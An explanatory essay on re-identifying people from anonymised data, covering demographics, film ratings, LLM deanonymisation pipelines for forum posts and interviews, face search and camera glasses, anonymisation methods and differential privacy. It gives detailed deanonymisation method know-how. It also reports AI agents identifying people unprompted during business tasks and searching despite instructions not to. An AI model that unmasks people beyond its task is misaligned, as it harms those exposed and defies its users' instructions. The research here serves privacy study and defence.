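In the 1990s, most American states collected hospital records that left out patients' names but often kept their ZIP code, birth date and sex. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list gave the same three facts with each voter's name and address, so anyone could match it to the hospital records. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her laboratory, her earliest example was the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state.

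The method works because there are many more combinations of these facts than people. Cambridge had five ZIP codes, so with two sexes and a hundred years of birthdays there were 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly, about 86% of them would have a unique combination. The real share would be lower because voters cluster, especially in a university town with many people aged about 20.

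Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that the three facts probably made 87% of Americans unique. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got only 61% for the same year and 63% for 2000, and could not explain the difference. His figure is safer to use because he describes his method in enough detail for others to repeat it. He also found that with only the year of birth instead of the full date, the share of unique people falls from 63% to 0.2%.

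A person can be unique in a dataset and still be hard to name. Sweeney's team later tried to identify volunteers who had shared their DNA data with the Personal Genome Project. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 volunteers had given all three facts, and the team named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames. Many of the others were probably unique too, but missing from the voter rolls and other public records that the team used.

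Film ratings can single people out even more effectively. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. The company said that subscribers probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, partly because it had released only a small sample. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a program that compares a few of a person's ratings with every record and gives more weight to films with fewer ratings. A film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.

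The program reports a match only if the best record scores clearly higher than the second best, which largely answers Netflix's point about the sample. When the researchers deleted the target's record and searched again, the program usually reported no match. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%.

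Narayanan and Shmatikov used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to put names to the Netflix records. They tried this on only a few dozen users, as a proof of concept, so the test doesn't show what share of subscribers they could have named. After identifying users, they inferred apparent political preferences from each user's full list of films.

Phone records are similarly distinctive. In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, could single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). To name one of them, an attacker would still have to know where a particular person was on four occasions. A colleague might know that, or anyone who reads the person's dated holiday posts.

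Attacks like these used to require a custom program. Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave AI agents plain-language instructions to find Netflix users in pools of 1,000 (*From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, 2026). With two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the original method and 53% for Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time. But the pools were about 480 times smaller than the full dataset and always contained the target.

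### From posts to a name in four stages

Most of what people write online is unstructured text, unlike ratings and dates. In February 2026, Lermen and his co-authors, most of them at ETH Zurich, showed that language models can match people from ordinary posts. Their method has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate.

Suppose a forum user has mentioned running a veterinary practice in Leeds, singing in a choir and owning a three-legged greyhound. In the extraction stage, a language model reads all the user's posts and summarises these facts. In the search stage, software turns the summary into a list of numbers, as a recognition network does with a face, and retrieves the named profiles with the most similar lists, perhaps a hundred vets and choir singers in Yorkshire. In the reasoning stage, a model compares these candidates with the user and picks one or none. It might reject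 a vet who qualified two years after the user first complained about running the practice. In the calibration stage, the attacker keeps only the matches for which the model's confidence is above a chosen threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable names.

The researchers also tested a simpler approach, in which an AI agent with web search did the whole job. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links, account names and other direct identifiers, but kept facts such as employers and interests. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%), named 25 wrongly and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each profile cost $1 to $4, and the researchers say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

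The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics, with a precision of 72%. It also identified 9 of 36 people who had posted in a careers forum, with one wrong guess. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of the careers posts contained only general remarks about software engineering.

To measure what each stage contributes, Lermen and colleagues reversed the direction. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An employer who wanted to find out what a named employee writes under a pseudonym would face the same task. The table shows the share of accounts found at two levels of precision:

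| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extraction and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same with reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% somewhat exaggerates the progress, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed their method for ratings, not for job titles and programming languages. The 45.1% is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of how results change with the number of candidates, the method that produced it found only 33.0% of accounts among 89,000 users at 99% precision. The two figures should agree, and chance doesn't easily explain the gap. With either figure, reasoning made a large difference, since searching alone found about 4% in both analyses.

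### How much text, and how many candidates

Results were much lower when the attacker had only opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who posted both in a large film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and treated the two sets of posts as if they came from different people. The method could use only the films each user had discussed, with the approximate date and how much the user seemed to like each one. At 99% precision it matched 2.8% of users, which is about 274 correct matches and three wrong ones. The more films a user had mentioned in both places, the easier the match:

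| Films mentioned in both places | Users | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Narayanan and Shmatikov could single out most Netflix subscribers from two ratings, but they had exact scores and dates accurate to within three days. On Reddit, a model had to estimate the score from the tone of a comment, and a user might discuss the same film in two forums months apart.

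A test with far more text gave much better results. The researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, with 100 or more comments in each. Among 10,000 candidates, the full method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. The film test had about as many candidates, so the method probably did better here because hundreds of comments on many subjects reveal more than a few opinions about films.

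The share of accounts the method found fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. In the LinkedIn test, at 90% precision, it found 82% of accounts among 100 candidates, 68% among 1,000 and 55% among 89,000. On average, the share fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, the method would still find about 45% among a million candidates, though nobody has tested this.

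All these tests guaranteed that the target was among the candidates. Outside a test, many targets will not be. Let π be the share of targets who are in the pool. Of those, let T be the share whom the attack matches correctly and M the share whom it matches to the wrong person. Let F be the share of absent targets for whom it names somebody anyway. Then

precision = πT / [πT + πM + (1 − π)F]

Suppose that T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 1%. If every target is in the pool, 91% of the names the method gives are right. If only one target in 100 is in the pool, 32% are right, although T, M and F are unchanged.

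An attacker can compensate by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one target in 10,000 were in the pool, an attacker could keep 90% precision and still find about 9% of the targets who were in it. This is the least convincing of their results, because it requires the attack to name somebody for no more than about one absent target in a million, and they tested it on only 5,000. Even if the attack made no mistakes on those 5,000, the true rate of such mistakes could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, in which case fewer than 2% of the names would be right.

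### Are people with linked accounts easier to find?

Researchers can check a match only if they already know who the person is, so they usually study people who have not hidden their identity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile may never have cared about anonymity, and has probably revealed more than the average user. They therefore expect their tests to overestimate how many people an attacker could find. However, they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary profiles, because a careful attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on them.

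That argument is reasonable, but it does not show that the 90% precision would also carry over. If the agent found only 5% of a more careful group, or 17 people in 338, and still made 25 wrong guesses, its precision would be 40%. To restore it to 90%, the attacker would have to raise the threshold and lose some of the 17 correct matches.

Studies of people who had not advertised their identity find fewer matches. Ko and colleagues gave an agent 30 anonymised ChatGPT conversations chosen for their personal content, and it identified one person. It did better on 40 of the search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, naming 10 people whose identities the researchers could support with public evidence. But the researchers had picked those 40 from about 1.6 million because each repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests.

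### Redacted interviews

The best evidence about people who expected to stay anonymous comes from interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic had asked 1,250 people how they use AI in their work and removed direct identifiers from the transcripts. Early in 2026, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University used an AI agent to identify six of 24 scientists from descriptions of their research. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about past research. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of those matches correct. They did not count the other two because the transcripts contradicted some details in the public profiles. The nine make up about 7% of all 125 scientists in the collection.

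In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews in October. The same transcript can produce different names on different runs, so they accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Forty-three interviews (3.4%) met this standard. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the matches. Repeating a search exposes random guesses, but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

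Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews so that they could check their results. They chose people who had introduced themselves in a question-and-answer forum on Reddit, collected facts from the web pages those people had linked to, and had a model write an interview around the facts without naming the person. They then tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best combinations identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For six of the combinations, 89% to 97% of the high-confidence answers were correct, so an attacker could tell fairly well which answers to trust.

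Without web search, three models with public weights named 15% to 28% of the people, which they could only have done from what they had learned in training. With search, the hard part was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the results, the models identified them 91% of the time.

When only confident answers are counted, the models identified on average 51% of professors but 6% of actors. A professor's university, research field and publications appear in public indexes and together often identify one person, whereas everyone in a film's cast shares the same credit.

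The 47% is almost certainly too high for ordinary interviewees, because Wen and Li's subjects had publicised themselves and the model that wrote the interviews was told to include as many of the collected facts as it naturally could. The 3.4% comes from real interviews and is probably nearer the truth, although the search that produced it used a small model and a stronger one might find more. On 143 of the artificial interviews that at least one system had solved, GPT-4.1 mini, released in April 2025, named 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, named 95% at its highest reasoning setting.

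Removing names from the text helped only a little. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations in those 143 interviews, at least one system still identified the person in 85% of them. Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced their average accuracy from 75% to 22%, but did not always stop them from searching. Gemini 3.1 Pro named nobody correctly under this instruction, but the right name still appeared in its search results for 62% of the interviews.

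An AI agent may identify someone without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of fictional tables, one anonymous and one with names, each listing ten people, only one of whom appeared in both. When asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. The small tables made matching easy, but an analyst who combined two real files could learn somebody's identity by accident.

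### Face search engines

Someone can link a stranger's photo to a name in much the same way, using a face descriptor instead of the summary of posts. A face search engine collects pictures from public web pages, computes a descriptor for every face and stores it with the page's address. When someone uploads a photo, the engine returns the pages with the most similar faces. PimEyes sells these searches to the public, and Clearview AI sells them mainly to police.

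The pages the engine finds often include the person's name, so the engine doesn't need its own record of it. Even if Dunn has never put a picture of himself online, a supplier's website might show him at a trade fair with his name underneath. One such page would be enough to identify him, and he might not know it exists.

A larger collection of photos is more likely to include Dunn, but it also contains more men who look like him. If the engine wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million, a search through a billion faces returns about 1,000 strangers. Search engines therefore usually show a ranked list and leave the choice to the user, who may be poor at matching unfamiliar faces. Other clues can help, such as the same green pickup truck in one of the results.

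### Camera glasses

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected a face search engine to a pair of Meta's camera glasses. The glasses filmed passers-by, the engine found web pages showing the same faces, and a language model extracted the names. Public databases then provided further details, sometimes including a home address. The students published a video but withheld the software. All the components already existed, but combining them made identifying a stranger faster. The video shows successful cases, so it can't be used to estimate how often the system failed or gave the wrong name.

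By 2026, Meta had built parts of such a system itself. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, examined the glasses' phone app and found three face models, along with software that turns a face into a descriptor of 2,048 numbers and compares it with others stored on the phone. When Buchodi ran this code on a test photo, it found a match and displayed "Person Recognized". But Buchodi had to start the code by hand, found no evidence that it was active for ordinary users, and did not see Meta send any identities to the phone.

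The magazine WIRED found the same unreleased feature, which Meta called NameTag internally. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta said it was still only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code a day after WIRED found it, when the app was already on 50 million phones. *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Miller, 2026) also reports the removal. Meta could restore the code in a later update.

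Whom such glasses could identify depends mainly on whose descriptors they can search. If the phone stored only the wearer's friends, the glasses would name people the wearer could already recognise. If Meta supplied descriptors made from profile pictures on its social networks, they could name a large share of strangers. Even the friends-only version would sometimes give a stranger a friend's name, because most people on a street are not the wearer's friends. If it wrongly matched one in every 1,000 strangers, a wearer who passed 1,000 strangers a day would see one such mistake daily, on average.

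## Traits that can still be inferred once identity is removed

A record that no longer identifies someone can still reveal which groups they belong to. If camera glasses can't match a passer-by to a stored face, the wearer can still see that she is about 60 and smiling. Software that anonymises pictures and texts often keeps details like these deliberately, because the people who use the data need them. Engineers have also tried the opposite, hiding a person's sex or age while keeping the person identifiable, but this is harder.

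### Averaging faces

Newton, Sweeney and Malin's 2005 k-same method sorts the faces in a collection into groups of k similar ones and replaces each face with its group's average. If k is 10, ten people share one published picture, and an attacker who finds the right group still has only a one in ten chance of naming the right person. Zhao and Bülthoff's volunteers could tell whether a colleague's face was part of a blend of eight, but that does not break the limit, because the method hides only which of the k people a picture stands for.

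The limit also does not protect traits that the ten people share. Similar faces tend to belong to people of the same sex and about the same age, so the average usually shows both. *Face De-Identification* describes a variant called k-Same-Select, which guarantees that the average shows a chosen trait. It first divides the collection into separate sets, such as men and women, and averages only within each set. An average of ten women then reveals with certainty that each of them is a woman. This is like the earlier example of five men who all belong to one party, except that here the software has created the group.

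The limit of one in k also fails against an attacker with outside knowledge. If the attacker knows that nine of the ten people were abroad on the day of the photograph, they can conclude that it shows the tenth.

### Generated faces and what they keep

Newer methods replace the face with one generated by a neural network. DeepPrivacy, the best known, blacks out the face and generates a new one that fits the background and the positions of the eyes, ears, nose and shoulders. Because the original face is blacked out, the network cannot copy it. In a comparison on celebrity photographs in *Face De-Identification*, the recognition network FaceNet failed to match DeepPrivacy's faces to the original person in 94% of cases, compared with 79% for blurring, 45% for AnonymousNet and 35% for pixelation. AnonymousNet edits facial attributes, a category that includes age and glasses, so its low score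 shows that changing some of a person's apparent traits does not hide their identity well.

*NullFace* (Kung, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) anonymizes faces with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step. The method runs the model backwards to find the noise that would produce the original photograph, then runs it forwards again. As it runs forwards, the method steers it with the person's own face descriptor multiplied by −1, which pushes the new face away from the old one. The noise still contains the expression, gaze direction and head pose, so the new face keeps them.

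Keeping these details slightly reduces privacy. When the model skipped the backward step and generated a face from scratch, recognition networks matched at most one in 1,000 faces to the original, compared with between one and six in 1,000 for the full method. But expressions changed much more in the faces generated from scratch. The method can also leave part of a face untouched to keep a medical condition visible, so a doctor can publish a photo of a patient's acne with a stranger's features around it.

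*Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) extended DeepPrivacy to keep expression, lighting and skin colour. A classifier assigned the same emotion before and after anonymisation in 75% of pictures, compared with 53% for the original DeepPrivacy. The researchers want to keep skin colour so that anonymised collections remain representative, but skin colour is also a clue to ethnicity.

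*Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models* (Labarbarie, Itier and Puech, 2025) describes an anonymisation system that can restore the original face. It turns the photograph into 12,288 noise values, and a secret key determines which values in the face area change sign. Applying the same key again changes them back. A key with one wrong digit produces a realistic image of another stranger. Even with the right key, recognition networks accepted only 39% to 71% of the restored faces, compared with 91% to 99.6% before anonymisation.

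| Method | Kept on purpose | How well it hides identity |
|---|---|---|
| k-Same-Select | Sex, expression | At most one correct name in k |
| Kung and colleagues | Expression, gaze, head pose | Networks matched 0.2% to 0.4% of faces to the original; rival methods reached up to 14% |
| Celona and colleagues | Expression, lighting, skin colour | Average cosine similarity to the original of about 0.21 |
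| Labarbarie and colleagues | Background, hair, pose | Networks accepted 0.3% to 0.6% of same-person pairs |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each row uses a different measure. A cosine similarity does not measure what share of people an attacker could name. Other systems deliberately keep demographic traits. One system for photographs of dental patients replaces the patient's face with one of more than 300 artificial faces, chosen based on the patient's race, age and sex.

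### Guessing politics from an anonymised face

Among Kosinski's studio volunteers, demographics and face together predicted political views with a correlation of 0.31, enough to put two random people in the right political order about 60% of the time. Age, gender and ethnicity alone had a correlation of 0.23, which would give about 57%. An anonymiser that replaced the face but kept these three traits perfectly could therefore make the person unrecognisable while reducing the accuracy of political guesses by only about three percentage points.

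This is an estimate, because the tests of these anonymisers measured things like expression and pose, not political guesses. It may be too low for photographs that people choose themselves. In Kosinski's profile pictures, head pose, expression, glasses and facial hair together were enough to tell the liberal from the conservative in 59% of pairs, and some anonymisers are designed to keep pose and expression. Most also leave the surroundings unchanged. If Walter Dunn's neighbour replaced Dunn's face, the pickup truck, the feed company's cap and the wooden church would still be in the picture.

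### A filter that kept the smile

A smile can survive in a picture that hides both sex and identity. Whitehill and Movellan (2011), in *Discriminately Decreasing Discriminability with Learned Image Filters*, wanted to send face pictures to online workers for labelling without showing them who was in the pictures. They reduced each face to 16 by 16 pixels and multiplied every pixel by its own weight. To choose the weights, they measured how clearly two groups of pictures differ with a ratio J, the variance between the groups divided by the variance within them. A computer then searched 1,740 faces for the weights that minimise

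log (J for men and women ÷ J for smiling and not smiling)

plus a penalty on large weights. A further step turned the filtered pictures back into something that looked like a face.

Ten online workers looked at pairs of pictures, and the researchers counted the majority's answer. With the filter, the workers picked the smiling face 96% of the time, about the same as without it (94%). Their accuracy at telling the man from the woman fell from 98% to 58%. Showing only the mouth, the obvious alternative, preserved the smile equally well, but the workers could still tell the man from the woman 74% of the time.

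The filter also hid identity, though the researchers had not designed it to. When workers tried to match a filtered face to one of ten clear photographs, the majority's choice was right 15% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. With unfiltered pictures, every worker was right every time. Whitehill and Movellan suggest that sex is one of the main ways faces differ, so removing it also removes much of a person's identity. A simpler explanation is that a filter tuned to preserve the smile removes most other information about the face.

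The test had only 20 filtered faces, so 15% is three correct answers, and guessing would give two. The best single worker got six. If all ten workers had been guessing, the chance of at least one doing that well would still be about one in ten.

A more serious limitation is that only people took these tests. Whitehill and Movellan note that many of the filters they learn are reversible, so information is lost in the step that makes the picture look like a face again. That step restores the clearer features and leaves the others faint. A classifier trained on many such pictures might detect traces that the workers missed.

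### Hiding sex while keeping identity

An airport gate has to recognise travellers but doesn't need their sex or age. Several research groups have therefore tried to remove such traits from face descriptors while keeping identity. Early attempts added noise to pictures to fool a gender classifier. *Unsupervised Enhancement of Soft-biometric Privacy with Negative Face Recognition* (2020) criticises one of these attempts because its noise fooled only one classifier.

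Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021), in *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement*, list the results that the inventors of later methods reported. Chance is about 50% for sex, and the inventors measured recognition errors in slightly different ways:

| Method | Sex classified correctly, before and after | Recognition errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SensitiveNets | 97.7%, 54.6% | 1.6%, 4.2% |
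| PFRNet | 95.1%, 58.6% | 1.8%, 2.8% |
| Incremental Variable Elimination | 94.8%, 77.9% | 3.1%, 3.8% |
| PE-MIU | 89.5%, 50.2% | 0.5%, 0.6% |

PE-MIU appears to hide sex completely with almost no loss of matching accuracy. It cuts the descriptor into small blocks and shuffles them, and an adapted comparison program can still match two shuffled descriptors of the same person. Shuffling defeats a classifier that relies on each number being in a fixed place, but it doesn't remove any of the numbers.

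Osorio-Roig and colleagues inferred sex from protected descriptors without training a classifier. Their attacker collects photographs of people whose sex is known, runs them through the same protection, and compares the results with a stolen descriptor. If most of the closest matches are women, the attacker guesses that the descriptor is a woman's. Against PFRNet and PE-MIU, these guesses were correct up to about 90% of the time. If half the people are women and both kinds of error are equally common, 90% accuracy recovers a little over half of the one bit of information in a person's sex.

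The attack works because a protected descriptor must still give high similarity scores to faces that looked alike before protection, or it could not be used to recognise people. Strangers who look alike are usually of the same sex, so their protected descriptors remain similar. An attacker could also train a new classifier on the same labelled examples, and testing a protection method only on an old classifier leaves this possibility unchecked.

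Even if a method perfectly removed sex from a descriptor, anyone who could still match the descriptor to a passport could read the person's sex there. Knowing who someone is usually makes it possible to find out their sex, but the reverse isn't true.

### Masking and rewriting text

Standard software for anonymising text masks names, addresses and other fixed categories, but misses clues that take some reasoning to notice. Suppose a writer mentions having been 9 when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. If a tool masks only one of these remarks, it has removed half of the clues, but a reader can still work out the writer's age from the other.

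*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) measured how much can still be inferred from masked text, using 426 of the Reddit profiles from the team's earlier study. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labelled attributes from the original comments, and still inferred 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure service had masked the comments.

The researchers then used language models to hide the writer's attributes. One model guesses the attributes and explains which words it relied on, another rewrites those words, and the two repeat the process. With GPT-4 in both roles, accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the explanations, five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 hid less than two rounds with them.

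The rewritten texts were also better to read. In the table, the ratings run from 0 to 1 and come from 50 people who judged samples of artificial comments:

| Measure | Azure masking | Three rounds of rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| All attributes inferred | 66.3% | 45.3% |
| Country inferred | 59.2% | 46.1% |
| State inferred | 14.3% | 0% |
| City inferred | 24.6% | 1.3% |
| Readability | 0.38 | 0.90 |
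| Meaning preserved | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Usable in an online conversation | 0.37 | 0.88 |

Location shows most clearly that rewriting can remove information that identifies a writer while leaving information about the groups they belong to. Rewriting removed almost all the information about the writer's city, but GPT-4 could still name the country nearly half the time. Knowing the city would greatly help someone trying to find the writer. In a country of 340 million people, knowing that someone lives in a particular city of 100,000 provides almost 12 more bits of identifying information than knowing only the country.

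Some of the remaining accuracy comes from the topic of a text rather than from details an editor could delete. In one case, the rewriting had removed every reference to the writer's sex from a comment about shades of lipstick, but GPT-4 still correctly guessed that the writer was a woman. Only stopping the writer from discussing lipstick would prevent the guess. Staab and his co-authors are unsure whether to count such an attribute as anonymised.

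### One sentence in five versions

Suppose Walter Dunn writes a sentence about his shop on a public forum, and an anonymiser makes it vaguer step by step. The numbers of businesses are round assumptions:

| Version | Businesses that fit | What the step hides | What the step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My wife and I have run the feed store in Alder Falls since 1998." | 1 | | |
| "My wife and I have run a feed store in a small town since 1998." | 200 | The town | Locals no longer know which shop he means |
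| "My wife and I have run a shop in a small town for years." | 100,000 | His trade and a clue to his age | Farmers have no reason to ask him about feed |
| "We have run a shop in a small town for years." | 150,000 | His marriage and probably his sex | Readers can't tell who runs it with him |
| "I have worked for myself for years." | 15 million | The shop, the town and his partner | Nearly everything he wanted to say |

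The second version hides Dunn from strangers but probably not from a feed salesman who knows most of the 200 shops. An attacker would need about 17 more bits of information to find the shop from the third version. But anyone who believes that small-town shopkeepers tend to be conservative can make the same guess about Dunn's politics from any of the first four versions. Only the last step weakens that guess, and it leaves little reason to publish the sentence.

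### When people rewrite their own words

*Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026) tested how well 240 Americans could do this kind of rewriting. An earlier version of the study (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Each participant read four short comments by invented people, each of which revealed one of eight attributes. Participants first judged which attributes a language model could infer. They spotted the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Location was the easiest to spot and occupation the hardest.

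Participants were then told the attribute and asked to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber is a tool that detects personal details in messages. Among the comments where it detected anything, it succeeded with 24% when it replaced the details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. People would probably do worse than 28% in everyday use, because nobody would tell them which attribute could be inferred from their words.

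One comment was about a royal ghost in the Munich Residenz palace. ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model could still infer Munich. A participant changed the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch to a man, and cut "ornate". The model could then no longer infer Munich, but the story was duller. Another comment mentioned "my wife". Replacing the phrase with a placeholder hid the marriage, but replacing it with "a family member" did not, because the model's reasoning was that people with families are often married.

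Paraphrasing was the most common strategy and the least effective. It appeared in 60% of a sample of 124 rewrites and blocked the inference in 37% of those cases, compared with 63% for leaving out words, 67% for using more general terms, and 71% for adding ambiguity. These rates can't be compared with the overall success rate of 28%, because the sample was meant to contain equal numbers of successes and failures. The 71% represents only 10 of 14 rewrites, so the study doesn't show which of the three more effective strategies is best.

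### Rewriting without sending the text away

Anyone who uses a company's language model to anonymise a text must first send the company the original. To avoid this, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (*GRASP*, 2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite texts on the user's device. They report that their model removed substantially more private information than larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with a similar or better overall balance between privacy and usefulness.

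A privacy test can mislead if it relies on a single attacker. When the researchers rewarded the model only for making one attacker guess wrong, it disguised the clues just enough to do so, and a stronger attacker could still use them. The researchers fixed this by penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed the model to delete the clues.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect, with accuracy falling from about 50% to below 5% on open models. Part of the defence works by getting the attacking model to refuse to answer. The clue stays in the text, so a human reader or a model that doesn't refuse can still use it.

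### Why correlation sets a floor

All these methods face the same trade-off. Call the secret S, the useful information U and the published record Y. The publisher wants Y to contain as little information as possible about S and enough about U. In bits, with I for the information that one thing gives about another and H(U|Y) for the uncertainty about U that remains after seeing Y,

I(S;Y) ≥ I(S;U) − H(U|Y)

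If the record shows the useful part with certainty, H(U|Y) is zero, and the record must reveal at least as much about the secret as the useful part does. Better software cannot lower this minimum, and the publisher can lower it only by making the useful part less certain.

The height of the floor depends on what the publisher wants to keep:

- If a picture has to show a person's age, sex and ethnicity and the secret is their politics, the floor is about 0.04 bits, judging by Kosinski's studio volunteers.
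- If the picture has to show only sex and the secret is identity, the floor is 1 bit, which still leaves half the population as candidates.
- If the record has to identify the person and the secret is sex, the floor is again 1 bit, but this time that is the whole secret.

The inequality explains why it is easier to remove identity while keeping a trait than to hide the trait while keeping identity. The last case assumes an observer who can look the person up. Someone who steals a descriptor but has nothing to compare it with may learn much less, so methods that hide sex can still be worth using.

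### What differential privacy does not promise

The tests described so far show only how well a method resists the attackers the researchers tried. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the attacker. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) contrasts this guarantee with the weaker working standard used by most text anonymisers, which is whether an attacker with some background knowledge can infer an attribute.

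Let M be a procedure that publishes a result from a dataset, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less any one person's record can change what gets published. The term δ allows for rare exceptions and can be zero. Procedures usually limit each record's influence by adding random noise.

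For example, suppose a pollster asks 1,000 men in Dunn's town whether they vote conservative. Each man secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he answers truthfully, and if it lands tails, he tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A conservative then says yes with 75% probability and anyone else with 25% probability, so nobody can be sure of a man's politics from his answer. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero.

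If 600 of the 1,000 men are conservative, about 550, or 55%, will say yes. The pollster subtracts the 25% who would say yes even if nobody were conservative, then doubles the remaining 30% to get 60%. This estimate is usually accurate to within about three points. A neighbour who reads the result can guess that Dunn votes conservative with a 60% chance of being right, even if Dunn never took part. The guarantee still holds, because it limits only how much a man's own answer adds to what others can infer about him.

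Applying differential privacy to a face does not necessarily protect traits either. The IdentityDP method separates the part of a face's numerical representation that carries identity from the part that carries other attributes, and adds noise only to the identity part. It deliberately leaves the other attributes unchanged so that the new face resembles the old one. In *Face De-Identification*'s test with FaceNet, IdentityDP hid identity in 91% of pictures.

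Researchers could also use differential privacy to fit a regression that predicts political views from faces. Its weights would then reveal very little about any one volunteer who supplied a photograph, but anyone with the weights could still use them to guess strangers' political views.

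## Whether inferring a trait violates privacy, in ethics and in law

Differential privacy can protect the volunteers whose photographs are used to train a regression, but it does not protect the strangers whose politics someone then uses the regression to predict. People disagree about whether the prediction wrongs those strangers, and the answer depends a good deal on who makes the prediction and what they do with it.

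### The argument and four hard cases

The simplest argument against inferring someone's politics is that people may decide who learns their political views, which is also why ballots are secret. An inference can reveal views that someone has chosen to withhold, so anyone who infers them without consent takes that decision away from the person and wrongs them.

Rumbold and Wilson (2019), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that publishing one fact does not waive the right to privacy over other facts that people can infer from it. Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo on a public page but leaves the field for political views blank, and a company correctly guesses from her face that she is conservative. On their view, posting the photo did not waive her right to privacy over her politics. That seems right if she could not have foreseen the inference, but it is less convincing if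 she was wearing a campaign badge. Guesses from a face descriptor are plainly unforeseeable, since people cannot tell from looking at their own faces what a recognition network will measure.

The argument works less well when the guess is false. If an employer's software wrongly labels a man a socialist and the employer drops him from a shortlist, the software has revealed nothing about him, yet he still seems to have been treated worse than the woman. He can complain that the employer misjudged him and that it used politics to choose staff, and the second complaint would hold even if the label were correct. An objection to inference therefore needs a principle of fair treatment as well as one of privacy.

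Some guesses are never used. Austria's postal company used social and demographic data to calculate which addresses were likely to be interested in which party's advertising. One man learned that it had assigned him a strong affinity with a particular party. The company had not passed this on to anyone, but he was offended and said that he felt exposed. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in his case (C-300/21) that breaking data protection law does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He would have to show damage, though it need not be serious. Under the ruling, whether the company did something wrong and whether it harmed him are separate questions, which the simple argument combines.

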